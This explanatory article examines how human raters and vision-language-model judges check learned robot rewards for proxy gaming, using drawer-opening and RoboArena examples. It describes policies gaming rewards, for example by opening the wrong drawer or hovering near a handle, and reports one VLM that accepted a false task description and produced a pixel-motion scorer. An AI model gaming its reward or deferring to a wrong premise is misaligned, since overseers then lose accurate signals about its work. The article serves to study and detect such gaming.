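# Human and vision-language-model judges of robot task success as checks on learned rewards

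## How a robot's reward is checked against verdicts on the task

In reinforcement learning, a robot attempts a task, a program scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the robot's controller so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The reward is a proxy for something a person wants, such as an open drawer or a clean table. A robot can sometimes raise its reward without doing the task any better, which is called proxy gaming. A common way to look for proxy gaming is to record the robot's attempts, have a judge decide which ones succeeded, and compare those verdicts with the reward. The judge may be a person or, increasingly, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text.

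### One task, from instruction to verdict

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm on the instruction "open the middle drawer", with the drawer above it already partly open. The arm is controlled by a policy, a learned program that turns a robot's observations into actions. The policy receives camera images and issues a short burst of motion, and it repeats this cycle 75 times in one attempt. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe this loop and stress that completing a task depends on the physical effects of the actions, which may not follow even when the sequence of actions is plausible. For example, a gripper can close without gripping anything, and a robot washing a cup can make every motion correctly but leave the cup dirty.

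Luo and colleagues sort rollouts (recordings of single attempts) by the simulator's record of where the drawers ended up. A rollout is a success if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. It is a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer falls short of that and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. Most of the remaining failures make little progress of any kind. The initial policy, which had not yet been optimized against the reward under test, succeeded in 88 of 512 rollouts (17.2%), opened the wrong drawer in 72 and failed in some other way in 352.

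The reward in the main experiment comes from a model that takes the instruction and eight frames of the rollout and returns a probability of success. A judge would give a verdict from much the same material, and the two jobs can be similar enough for one model to do either. But training pushes the policy towards whatever raises the reward, and a judge is not subject to this pressure if its verdicts are never used in training.

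### Where the reward comes from

In a simulator, a programmer can write the drawer reward in one line: 1 if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open, 0 otherwise. This reward gives the policy little to learn from at the start, because more than four attempts in five score 0, and an attempt that reached 40 mm scores the same as one that never touched the handle. A shaped reward adds credit for intermediate steps. In one version that Luo and colleagues used, the policy receives the change in the fraction of the 54 mm covered. Pulling the drawer to 27 mm adds 0.5 and pushing it back subtracts 0.5, so (apart from a slight discount on later rewards) sliding it back and forth gains nothing. Other shaping terms are easier to exploit. For example, a robot rewarded for keeping its gripper near the handle can collect reward by hovering there without opening the drawer.

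Rewards of this kind need a formula for each task and a measurement to put into it. Those that apply the task's stated criterion to the measured state are ground-truth rewards, which researchers use as controls. But an ordinary kitchen drawer has no position sensor to supply the measurement. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) report in *RoboReward* that real-robot training has instead relied on people who label episodes by hand, or on brittle hand-written rewards that engineers tune by long trial and error.

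A learned reward removes most of that work. A trained model takes the video and the instruction and returns the score, so a new task needs a new instruction but no new success formula. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods of this kind. One training run on the drawer task used 5,040 rollouts, which would take a person a lot of work to watch and score.

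Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), the model that scored the drawer rollouts, is a general VLM trained further on more than a million robot and human recordings. It produces three outputs: how far along the task is at each frame, how likely it is that the task is done, and, given two videos, which one carries out the instruction better. For expert demonstrations, the progress label is the fraction of the video that has elapsed, so the fourth frame of eight gets 0.5. Failed attempts have no such natural label, so the model learns from them by comparison, and is trained to prefer a successful demonstration to a failure at the same task. The team also made artificial negative examples by playing part of a demonstration backwards and by pairing a video with the instruction for a different task.

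Learned rewards can work on real robots. Lee and colleagues trained a robot arm to pull out a drawer, starting from a policy that succeeded 10% of the time. The success rate rose to 90% with a person's pass-or-fail verdicts as the reward, 80% with scores from their own model, RoboReward 8B, and 45% with scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so training on the person's verdicts produced two more successes than training on RoboReward's scores. On a second task, moving a toy monkey onto a towel, it produced five more (75% against 50%).

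### What a verdict can look like

The simplest verdict is pass or fail. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) gave thirteen models the instructions and recordings for 2,197 attempts and asked whether each attempt succeeded. These verdicts are easy to count, but they don't distinguish a drawer that stopped at 50 mm from one that never moved.

A graded score can distinguish these cases. The rubric of Lee and colleagues runs from 1, where nothing relevant to the goal has changed, through 3, where there is good progress but a major requirement or several requirements are violated, to 5, where the final state meets every requirement. The 50 mm drawer might get a 4. An opened upper drawer should get a 1, since nothing about the middle drawer has changed, although a rater could easily score it higher because the pull was clean. Lee and colleagues chose five levels partly because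 people annotate them more consistently than a continuous scale, and partly because, in their simulated tasks, models trained to predict progress worked better as rewards than a model trained to predict only success or failure.

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better. In RoboArena, evaluators at several institutions test robot policies without knowing which policy is running. According to *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), they score each rollout from 0 to 100, then pick the better of two and write a short reason, such as an unstable grasp or a careless placement. These preferences help rank policies but don't show whether either rollout succeeded, because an evaluator can prefer one rollout even when both leave the middle drawer shut.

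The most detailed verdict is a progress curve. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to verify robot behaviour, includes a procedure called reward sketching, in which an annotator watches the video and draws a line between 0 and 1 along its timeline. The line can show that a drawer opened and then got knocked shut, which a verdict on the last frame would miss. A model that draws the curve can appear to track progress when it is only tracking time, because the two advance together in successful demonstrations. A benchmark study by Liang and colleagues, covered in the survey, included a control that ignored the video and returned only elapsed time. The control scored a perfect 1.000 on the field's usual test, which checks whether later frames of successful attempts get higher values.

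### Counting a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts on 200 drawer rollouts, and a sensor on the drawer supplies the truth. The counts below are invented.

| | Middle drawer open | Middle drawer not open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged a success | 30 | 24 | 54 |
| Judged a failure | 10 | 136 | 146 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The 24 failures judged successes are false accepts, so the false-accept rate is 24/160, or 15% of all failures. The 10 successes judged failures are false rejects, so the false-reject rate is 10/40, or 25% of all successes. Plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, (30 + 136)/200, or 83%.

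When most rollouts fail, as they do early in training, plain accuracy barely distinguishes a useful judge from one that always answers "failure". If 160 of 200 rollouts fail, a judge that correctly labels 75% of the successes and 85% of the failures has an accuracy of 83%, while one that always answers "failure" has an accuracy of 80%. Balanced accuracy separates the two more clearly because it averages the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly. The first judge gets (0.75 + 0.85)/2 = 0.80, and the second gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.50, the same as coin-flipping. Navasardyan and colleagues report balanced accuracy for this reason.

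Although the judge's balanced accuracy is respectable, 24 of the 54 rollouts it accepted (44%) were failures. The judge wrongly accepts only 15% of failures, but most of the rollouts were failures. If half had been successes, the same error rates would have made only one in six accepted rollouts a failure.

Judges that return a score need a measure that does not depend on the pass mark. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn success scores above a randomly drawn failure, with ties counting half. The judge in the table has 40 × 160 = 6,400 such pairs. It ranks 30 × 136 = 4,080 of them correctly and ties on 2,080 (both accepted or both rejected), so its AUROC is (4,080 + 1,040)/6,400 = 0.80. This equals its balanced accuracy, as is always the case for a judge that gives only two verdicts.

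AUROC has its own way of flattering a judge, and the drawer task shows it. On the initial policy's rollouts, Luo and colleagues measured an AUROC of .850 for Robometer's scores, successes against all failures. Against the wrong-object failures alone it was .539, with an interval that includes chance. Against the other failures it was .914. The overall figure is an average of those two, weighted by how many failures of each kind there are. Wrong-object failures made up 72 of 424, or 17%, so

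0.17 × .539 + 0.83 × .914 = .85.

Robometer distinguished an open drawer from an idle arm but barely distinguished the middle drawer from the upper one. The aggregate result doesn't show this because most of the cases it averages are idle arms.

### From a gap to an accusation

Suppose the policy then trains against the learned reward, and we record 200 fresh rollouts. The mean reward has climbed from 0.30 to 0.45, but the judge passes 55 rollouts, compared with 54 before training. The divergence is this gap between the change in reward and the change in the judge's verdicts. The usual inference is that the policy has found a behavior that earns reward but isn't part of the task. On the drawer task, an obvious candidate is opening the upper drawer. The survey by Liang and colleagues gives another example, in which a robot sweeps a rag across the table but leaves the stain where it was. A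 score that follows motion will still rise.

The inference may well be right, but other causes can produce the same two numbers. There are also competing formal definitions of gaming.

The judge's errors can hide both real improvement and gaming. Suppose training raises the number of true successes from 40 to 60 in 200 rollouts. With the error rates in the table, the judge would pass 0.75 × 60 + 0.15 × 140 = 66 rollouts, only 12 more than before training. Suppose also that the trained policy approaches from a new angle and the arm now blocks the camera's view of the drawer, raising the false-reject rate to 40%. The judge would then pass 57 rollouts, up from 54, and a policy that improved by half would appear almost unchanged. Errors of this size are realistic for model judges, since the best of the thirteen that Navasardyan and colleagues tested had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77. Judge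 error can also hide gaming. If the judge accepts the upper drawer as readily as the reward does, it will pass more rollouts as the reward climbs, and no gap will appear between the two.

Shortcut learning is a different problem, in which the policy relies on a cue that accompanied success in training but does not define it. In a second task that Luo and colleagues studied, a robot has to stack a bright red cube on a block and leave a decoy cube alone. Their initial policy chose a cube by its position, and swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. If such a policy trains with the red cube always in the same place and the judge then watches it in rearranged scenes, the reward curve will look good but the verdicts will be poor, even if the reward has no flaw. Measuring reward and verdicts on the same rollouts removes the disagreement caused by the change of scene. For other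 cases, it helps to train a second policy from the same start on a ground-truth reward, because a habit that appears under both rewards is hard to attribute to the learned one.

A reward and a judge can disagree even when each is correct by its own standard. This can happen when there is a specification gap, a requirement that people hold but that neither the reward nor the stated success criterion contains. The 54 mm criterion has such a gap, because it counts a rollout as a success even if the robot drags the upper drawer out while opening the middle one, and a person watching might well disagree. Tian and colleagues show a robot spilling some nuts while pouring them from a cup onto a plate, and the scores from two reward models kept rising during the spill. The instruction did not mention spilling, but people mark it down anyway. In their companion example, a lid knocks into a bowl although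 the instruction forbade the collision, so the high rewards were plain errors.

Chance can also hide a real improvement. Experimenters typically compare robot policies on 20 to 30 real-world trials. Navasardyan and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that this is too few to separate the policies with statistical confidence. For example, if training raises the true success rate from 20% to 30%, and a perfect judge sees 25 rollouts before training and 25 after, the judge will count no more successes after training than before about one time in four.

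### Three views of what the check should rest on

Every kind of judge has a weakness. Wan and colleagues compared roughly 150 methods on how easily, early and often they give verdicts, and on how informative a high score is about the task. They found that methods that give verdicts more easily, earlier and more often tend to have less informative scores. Human judgments are closest to what the task was meant to achieve, but people are slow, expensive and not always consistent. A written rule is easy to apply once something measures the state it needs, but its verdicts are only as good as the rule. A learned model can judge almost any video, but its accuracy depends on how much the video differs from its training data.

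One view is that human ratings should be the reference, because success means doing what people wanted from the task. Another is that a VLM can replace the human rater if its errors have been measured against human labels, since only a model can rate every rollout. A third is that the physical outcome should be measured where possible, such as how many millimetres a drawer moved, so that the verdict doesn't depend on anyone's impression of a video.

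Much of the disagreement is about facts. Do human raters agree with one another, and are they right when they do? How often are VLM judges wrong, and do they miss the same failures as the reward? Does a judge that was accurate on the initial policy stay accurate after a policy has trained against it? The rest is about how large the gap between the reward and the verdicts must be, and what other evidence is needed, to call something gaming.

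## The view that human ratings are the reference

The main argument for measuring a reward against human verdicts is that people notice when a robot breaks an unwritten requirement, as with the spilled nuts. The task began as something a person wanted and described in ordinary language, and a formula covers only the requirements its author thought of.

Human raters bring up such requirements when they explain their choices. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) includes several of the evaluators' written explanations. In one comparison, both robots earned the full score for taking an object out of a bowl, but the evaluator preferred the robot that set it on the table beside the bowl because that was more natural. In another, both robots finished the task, but one seemed to drop a computer mouse too early and had to pick it up again.

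Programmed success checks can also be wrong about whether a robot completed its task. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) reports an inspection of every failure that RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark with such checks, recorded for one policy running on two models. The inspectors attributed 121 of 173 failures with Gemini 4 Argon (70%) and 135 of 206 with Opus 5.5 (66%) to the benchmark rather than the policy. They were assessing their own policy, so they had a reason to blame the benchmark. But even if only half of those attributions are right, about a third of the recorded failures were not the policy's fault.

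An engineer could try to write the missing requirements down in a formal language such as signal temporal logic, which expresses conditions over time like "the lid never touches the bowl". Tian and colleagues accept that such rules are easier to debug than a learned reward, but point out that engineers have struggled to extend them to the variety of the open world. They also consider the worry that video leaves out force, touch and sound, and answer that people judge these recordings accurately without them. This answer is partly circular, because human judgement is also their standard of accuracy, and only an independent measurement could show whether the raters are right.

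### How RoboArena collects ratings

Atreya and colleagues set up RoboArena at seven universities that use the same type of robot arm. One session runs as follows.

1. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and returns only network addresses, so the evaluator doesn't know which policies they are.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction. Both are the evaluator's own choice.
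3. The evaluator runs policy A, puts the scene back as closely as possible, and runs policy B. Each run ends when the robot completes the task or reaches a fixed time limit.
4. The evaluator gives each rollout a score from 0 to 100, in proportion to the furthest progress the robot made.
5. The evaluator says which policy was better, by whatever standard seems right, and writes a short explanation.

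Hiding the policies' names keeps a rater from favouring a familiar one, and matching the starting conditions keeps one policy from getting an easier scene. The same procedure would also work as a check for proxy gaming, with the initial policy as A and the trained policy as B. If the reward is higher for B in nearly every pair but the raters don't prefer B that consistently, the reward has diverged from their judgment.

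To turn preferences into a ranking, the team started with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ and sets the probability that A beats B to σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If A's ability is 1 higher than B's, A wins about 73% of the time. The team then added terms for task difficulty, because comparing two policies on a task that both fail gives little information about either.

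They tested the rankings from pairwise comparisons against a much larger set of ratings. After each of 612 comparisons, the evaluator also ran and scored the other five policies in the pool, for 4,284 rollouts in all. The pairwise rankings matched the ranking from all those scores better than a conventional evaluation on 17 fixed tasks did. However, the larger ranking is also an average of human scores. The test usefully shows that a sample of human ratings predicts a larger set, but it can't show that the ratings are correct.

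The score and the preference also measure different things. They conflicted in 11% of comparisons, where either the scores were equal but the evaluator still had a preference, or the evaluator preferred the lower-scoring attempt. The evaluators' reasons suggest that preferences depend on speed, hesitation and apparent confidence as well as on the result. The score depends on the furthest point reached, so a robot that places a cup correctly and then knocks it over could still score well. Anyone who wants human ratings because people penalize mishaps should probably look at the preferences too.

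### One operator and three labels

Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026), in *ArmnetBench v0.1*, used a simpler verdict. An operator in the room supervised three robot stations at once, reset each scene by hand and labelled each rollout "successful" if the robot achieved the goal cleanly, "suboptimal" if it achieved the goal with a poor-quality finish, and "failure" if it did not achieve the goal.

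Operators gave the middle label to only 89 of 2,518 policy rollouts (3.5%), so in practice the scale was close to pass or fail. But in *Rollout then Recycle* (2026), the same team's note on its full data release, the suboptimal rollouts all come from four of the twelve tasks. Folding a tea towel had 39 suboptimal rollouts and 69 successful ones, so more than a third of the towels the robots managed to fold were folded badly. The release also includes a reward signal that is 1 for a success and 0 for everything else, so a policy trained on it would get the same reward for a badly folded towel as for an untouched one.

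ArmnetBench's procedure leaves more to the operator's discretion than RoboArena's. The operator randomized the objects' positions separately for each rollout, so one policy could get easier starts than another. Rollouts also had no fixed time limit, so an impatient operator might stop the robot and record a failure when it would have succeeded with more time.

### Three reward models against human scores

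Tian and colleagues used RoboArena's recordings to ask whether learned rewards put rollouts in the same order as people do. They tested three models.

ReWiND, like Robometer, is trained to predict progress as the elapsed fraction of a successful demonstration. It is also trained to give artificially altered demonstrations a score of 0. GVL needs no robot training. It prompts a general VLM (GPT-5 in this study) to score each frame from 0 to 100, with the frames shuffled so that the model can't simply raise the score with time. Dopamine is a VLM trained further to predict rewards. Its inputs are three camera views and a picture of the goal, which the team took from the end of a successful rollout that they then excluded from the test.

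The test covered 723 tasks with two to six rollouts each. The team sorted the tasks into seven types, ordered by what they considered increasing complexity: pick and place (427 tasks), push or pull (32), open or close (72), stack (47), reorient (68), pour (30) and tool use (47).

For each task c, they took every pair of rollouts with different human scores and called this set P_c. The disagreement is the share of those pairs that the reward model orders differently:

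D_c = (number of pairs in P_c ordered differently) / |P_c|

Suppose four rollouts of one task get these invented scores.

| Rollout | Human score | Model's total reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 14 |
| B | 60 | 17 |
| C | 60 | 9 |
| D | 0 | 10 |

There are six pairs, but B and C tie on the human score and drop out. Of the remaining five, the model gets A against B and C against D the wrong way round, so D_c = 2/5 = 0.4. The overall ordering accuracy weights each task by its number of pairs:

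accuracy = 1 − (Σ |P_c| D_c) / (Σ |P_c|)

If a second task has a single pair and the model orders it correctly, the accuracy over both tasks is 1 − (5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0)/6 = 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5. A task with six rollouts can contribute up to 15 pairs and a task with two rollouts at most one, so heavily sampled tasks have much more weight in the accuracy.

The three models' accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.77 on pick-and-place tasks. It fell to the low-to-mid 0.6 range for reorienting and pouring, and to between 0.52 and 0.62 for tool use, though the tool-use figures come from only 47 tasks. A reward that gets four in ten tool-use pairs wrong would be a poor guide for training.

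Tian and colleagues conclude that reward models systematically over-reward behaviour that people would reject. The accuracies alone don't establish this, because a model can misorder a pair by scoring the worse rollout too high or the better one too low. The support for over-rewarding comes from individual recordings, such as the spilled nuts. The human order is also based on the 0 to 100 scores rather than the preferences, and it drops ties. This removes many of the cases where two robots got equally far and the evaluator preferred the tidier one, and the argument for human ratings relies most on those cases.

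Newer models may do better. Liang and colleagues tested how well Robometer orders failed, suboptimal and successful rollouts. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Robometer reached 0.66, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for two versions of RoboReward. If there were no ties, 0.66 would mean that Robometer put 83% of pairs in the right order. However, three broad grades are easier to separate than scores out of 100.

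### Whether rollout length could change the ranking

Tian and colleagues scored each rollout by summing its rewards over every step, and they don't mention any correction for length. This could matter a great deal because GVL and ReWiND estimate task progress at each frame, so a robot that stays at 60% progress adds 0.6 to its total with every frame.

If a robot finishes a task in 20 frames, with progress rising evenly from 0.05 to 1, its frame-by-frame progress scores add up to 10.5. A second robot works at the same speed for 12 frames, then stays stuck at 0.6 until the time limit at frame 60. Its total is 3.9 + 48 × 0.6 = 32.7. The failure gets about three times the reward of the success, even though the model judged every frame correctly. RoboArena ends a run when the robot completes the task, so successes will tend to be shorter than failures and the error would often favor failures.

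Dividing by length doesn't fully solve the problem, since the failure averages 0.545 and the success 0.525. *ViStep-RL* (2026), which concerns visual agents and not robots, contains a proof for rollouts of equal length. If a failed attempt jumps to progress 1 − α and stays there, while a successful one advances steadily and finishes at step T, the failure has the higher total whenever α < ½ and T > 1/(1 − 2α). For a robot stuck at 0.6, α is 0.4, so the failure has the higher total in any rollout longer than five steps.

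Dopamine might avoid this problem. If the rewards that Tian and colleagues added up were changes in progress, the sum would equal final progress minus initial progress and would not depend on length. But training can bring the problem back. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a policy is rewarded for each change in progress and later rewards count for less, over a long enough horizon it gains by reaching a high-progress state quickly and staying there.

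So some of the measured disagreement could come from the addition and not from the models' judgement, but the whole pattern is harder to explain this way. Atreya and colleagues found that policies solved simple object handling more reliably than tool use, so early finishes should be more common in pick and place. Yet the reward models agreed with people best on pick and place.

The recordings are public, and *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026), from the data vendor Claru, lists 10,783 rollouts in the July 2026 release. A researcher could rank rollouts by length alone, counting shorter as better, and check how often that ranking matches the human one. Scoring each rollout by its last frame would be another useful comparison. Selvaraj and colleagues warn about length in their own data, where recordings of successes stop at completion and recordings of failures continue, and they advise training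 on clips of matched length.

Other evidence suggests that a better calculation would not remove the disagreement. RoboReward gives one score for a whole rollout, so no scores have to be added up. Its instructions, reprinted in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), are to judge only the final state and ignore time limits. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) compares several reward models with human ratings on 1,000 test cases. RoboReward's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.38 when it scored rollouts singly and 0.49 when it compared two (1 is perfect agreement). The best model reached 0.42 and 0.55. Judging only the final state also means a collision that leaves no trace in the last frame may not lower the score.

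### Showing a model real failures

Tian and colleagues think the disagreement arises mainly because reward models are given few examples of robots failing. To test this, they added such examples to GVL's prompt, without retraining the model, and measured the ordering accuracy again.

They first used text, with a language model condensing the evaluators' comments on each task into short descriptions, such as a robot that grasps the right object but never lets go. These descriptions made little or no difference. Adding video of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on pick-and-place and push-or-pull tasks, where failures tend to be easy to see, but it was not enough for tool use.

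The largest gains on difficult tasks came from also showing the model how the reward should change during a failure. RoboArena has no frame-by-frame human scores, so the team had GVL score each A/B pair ten times and kept a set of scores whose totals ranked the pair as the human had. The team then used the scores for the worse rollout as the example. With these examples, accuracy rose by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. In one recording, GVL's reward now fell sharply when the robot dropped a wiper.

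This supports the claim that human ratings contain information that the models lack. But the comments and preferences came from the same tasks that GVL then scored, so the experiment doesn't test whether the improvement extends to unrated tasks. The totals used to select the examples also have the length problem described above.

### What human ratings cost

The obvious objection is that people are too slow to watch the thousands of rollouts in a training run. On a real robot, someone also has to reset the scene. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a post by a researcher who once ran a robotics competition, describes the result on RoboArena's public leaderboard, which has many more policies than its evaluators can cover and puts warning labels on those with few ratings.

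Supporters can reply that rating is a small part of the work. Tian and colleagues argue that in robotics, producing the rollouts takes the most resources. Selvaraj and colleagues estimate that resetting and scoring together took about ten seconds of active operator time per rollout, or seven hours for all 2,518. They made this estimate afterwards, and it leaves out the time the operator spent watching.

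A check also needs to score only a sample of rollouts, whereas a training reward has to score every one. Atreya and colleagues got a good ranking of seven policies from about 100 comparisons. Finding a rare exploit is harder. If a policy exploits its reward in 1% of rollouts, a rater who watches 100 at random has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no example.

To address a shortage of raters, RoboArena gives evaluators a credit for each comparison they run, which they can use for a comparison involving their own policy. This gives people with a stake in the leaderboard a reason to become raters. In 2025 Atreya and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested the system against dishonest evaluators. Pertsch (2026), in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, reported some evidence of manipulation and said that the maintainers had taken steps to protect the benchmark. According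 to the leaderboard post, some teams had volunteered as evaluators but often failed to complete their assigned comparisons. Hiding the policies' names does not prevent this, so a check that relies on human ratings also needs raters with no stake in the result and a record of every abandoned session.

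## The view that a vision-language model can stand in for the human rater

Human raters can miss a rare exploit because they watch only a sample of rollouts, but a model can watch all of them. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) released an open success detector that takes about a quarter of a second per rollout on one rented processor, at a computing cost of about $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts. At that rate, judging all 5,040 rollouts from one training run on the drawer task would take 22 minutes and cost about a dollar, not counting video loading. A researcher could then inspect the rollouts where the reward and the verdict conflict.

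A model with fixed weights, a fixed prompt and a fixed pass mark also applies the same standard to every rollout, and a sceptic can rerun it on the same videos. These advantages are weaker for models that run only on a company's servers. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *D&A* that the hosted models their method relies on introduce randomness and give users limited control. The company may also update the model between the checks before and after training.

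Supporters of this view still need people to label a sample of rollouts to measure the model's errors. The plan works if the error rates from the sample also hold for the rollouts that people didn't label.

### Success as a question about a video

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version of the idea in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*. They treated success detection as visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image or video, and called the format SuccessVQA. Human raters marked whether each attempt succeeded and, if so, when. If raters disagreed, the majority decided, and the moment of success was the median of the marked times. The team cut the recordings into clips of about seven seconds, kept eight frames from each, and attached a question such as "Did the robot successfully insert the medium gear?" The right answer was "yes"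 if the clip ended in a successful state.

Flamingo, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, was trained to judge whether a task had succeeded and compared with detectors that other engineers had built for each setting. In a simulated playroom, where agents followed instructions such as fetching a book, Flamingo's balanced accuracy was 83.4% on new recordings of familiar tasks and 85.0% on recordings of new agents. Human raters reached only about 88%, because they disagreed with one another. On tasks that were missing from the training data, such as arranging objects in a square after training on arcs and triangles, Flamingo fell to 59.3% and the purpose-built detector to 49.9%, which is about chance.

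Changes of scene lowered Flamingo's scores less. On a real robot arm that inserted and removed gears, Flamingo scored 94.4% for inserting the medium gear, and the purpose-built detector scored 98.4%. Both figures are inflated because the test included the training episodes. When the team switched to a camera behind the basket, Flamingo's score fell to 89.8% and the purpose-built detector's fell to 53.1%. Adding unfamiliar objects to the basket lowered Flamingo's score by at most 4.5 points on any of the six gear tasks.

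The 85.0% on new agents is the most encouraging of these results for someone checking a reward, because a policy behaves differently after training and the judge must still be accurate. But training can favour behaviour because the reward overrates it, and that behaviour is a harder test for the judge than behaviour that is merely new.

### Getting a verdict out of a model

The simplest method is still to show a model the video and ask, but this can go wrong. Memmel and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 for frame-by-frame rewards for a video of a robot "unfolding the shirt", when the robot was folding it. The model wrote a short program that scored how much the pixels changed between frames, so any movement would have earned reward. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards assuming that the user's description is correct.

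Another method doesn't use the model's written answer at all. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and these probabilities contain more information than the one token it ends up writing. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, give a general VLM the video, followed by a statement that the robot completes the task, and ask whether the statement is true. The score after frame t is

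r_t = log p("True" | frames 1 to t, instruction).

The score is at most 0 and should rise as the video shows more of the task done, but it isn't usable as a probability of success. On 150 successful recordings with the correct instruction, the average score was −1.68, which corresponds to a probability of about 19%. With instructions from other tasks, it was −5.04, or less than 1%. The model responds to the instruction, but a pass mark of 50% would reject many real successes.

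For pass-or-fail decisions, Chen and colleagues therefore add two quantities, each standardized across the test set. The first is how much the margin between "True" and "False" grows from the first three sampled points of the video to the last three. The second is the margin between "Yes" and "No" in the model's direct answer about the whole video. With two sizes of the general model Qwen3-VL, this gave an AUROC of 0.939 and 0.965 on 279 recordings, compared with 0.930 for Robometer's trained success output. The test set is too small to confirm the smaller model's slight lead over Robometer, but the result is notable for a model with no robot training.

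Standardized scores average zero over the set used to standardize them. If a researcher checking a reward standardizes the scores from before and after training separately, both sets will average zero however much the policy has changed. To compare them, the researcher has to pool the two sets before standardizing.

TOPReward is also sensitive to prompt format. When Chen and colleagues wrapped the same prompt in the usual chat format, the correlation between the smaller Qwen model's scores and the order of the frames fell from 0.945 to 0.500. TOPReward also did much worse in a test by Memmel and colleagues, where a robot told to put the fruit in the bowl kept picking up an ice cream cone. It scored the cone and the banana about equally high. A wrong-object failure is harder to detect than an instruction from a different task, because everything except the object matches the instruction. However,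 Memmel and colleagues used the plain "True" score, not the combined one.

RoboJev compares the raw scores, z, that the model assigns to the tokens "true" and "false" before converting them to probabilities. Apart from two negligible constants, the formula is

p(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_true − z_false)/T)), with T = 0.9.

If "true" leads by 2, the probability of success is 0.90. T is a temperature fitted on validation recordings to bring the predicted probabilities closer to the observed success rates. Without it (T = 1), the same lead would give 0.88. RoboJev takes little compute because it needs only one pass through the model and writes no explanation, but a researcher who doubts a verdict has no reasoning to inspect.

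### One rollout, from frames to verdict

D&A (Describe and Assess) is slower but leaves a written record. The model describes the video before it is given the robot's task, which is meant to prevent the bias in the shirt example. In one published example, a two-armed robot tries to "turn on the light bulb."

The method first samples frames from the video and has a VLM list the objects in the scene. The VLM is given the instruction at this step so that it names objects at the right level of detail, but it also lists objects that don't matter to the task. In a separate call, the model receives the frames and the list, but not the instruction, and describes each frame. In the light bulb example, it describes the right arm moving down to a switch on the table and the gripper touching the switch for several frames while the bulb remains unlit. The left arm then touches the top of the bulb and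 withdraws, the right arm moves close to the plug, and both arms return to where they started.

A third call receives the instruction and the descriptions, but no images. It first describes the finished state, here with the bulb lit, the cord plugged in and the switch on, and then scores progress towards it. The scores rise to 30% while the gripper is on the switch, fall to 5% around when the left arm leaves the bulb, recover briefly to 25%, and end at 0. The written explanation is that the robot reached the switch but never flipped it.

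The example also mistakenly gives only 16 scores for 17 descriptions, so software that matches scores to frames would need to check for missing values.

Turning a progress score into pass or fail requires a pass mark, and the choice of mark can change the result. In another example, a robot had to measure exactly 16 g of coffee and stopped at 14.8 g. D&A described the shortfall correctly but gave the final state 92%. With a pass mark of 90%, a researcher would count this failure as a success.

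Each part of the method seems to contribute. Memmel and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well the final scores ranked failed, suboptimal and successful attempts in a set of recordings from unfamiliar settings. Prompting the model directly gave 0.486, and adding a written success criterion raised this to 0.561. Hiding the instruction from the describer then lowered it to 0.457, because the descriptions left out objects that mattered. Adding the object list raised it to 0.626.

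D&A also improves as general models improve, with no retraining. With GPT-6 Astra, it reached 0.714 on the same recordings, ahead of Robometer's 0.648. But its advantage over simpler prompting may shrink as models get stronger. On the RoboReward benchmark, D&A with GPT-6 Astra had an average error of 0.63 points on the five-point scale, the same as GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt and its highest reasoning setting.

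This method costs much more than RoboJev. Gemini 3.1 Pro takes 24 seconds and costs 3.5 cents per rollout, so judging the 5,040 drawer rollouts one after another would take about 33 hours and cost about $176. The scoring step also can't recover anything the description left out. Memmel and colleagues say that exact distances are hard to put into words, which is a problem when a drawer has to open 54 mm.

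### Verdicts on parts of a task

Both methods can also be applied to the separate steps of a task. ElMallah, Chhajer and Lee (2025), in *Score the Steps, Not Just the Goal*, propose StepEval, in which a person divides the task into subgoals and a VLM judges whether the robot achieved each one. Each rollout gets a list of ones and zeros, and the whole task succeeds only if every entry is 1. They cite a pancake-flipping policy that succeeded in only 17% of attempts but picked up the spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. It failed only when putting the pancake on the plate.

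Judging each subgoal separately could help locate proxy gaming. Suppose the subgoals for the drawer task are to grasp a handle, grasp the middle drawer's handle, and pull that drawer open. If training raises the reward and the success rate on the first subgoal but not on the other two, the policy is probably earning reward at the wrong drawer. However, each extra verdict is another chance for error. A judge that is right 95% of the time on each of four subgoals, with independent errors, gets all four right only 81% of the time. ElMallah and colleagues offer StepEval as a blueprint and report no measured accuracy for it.

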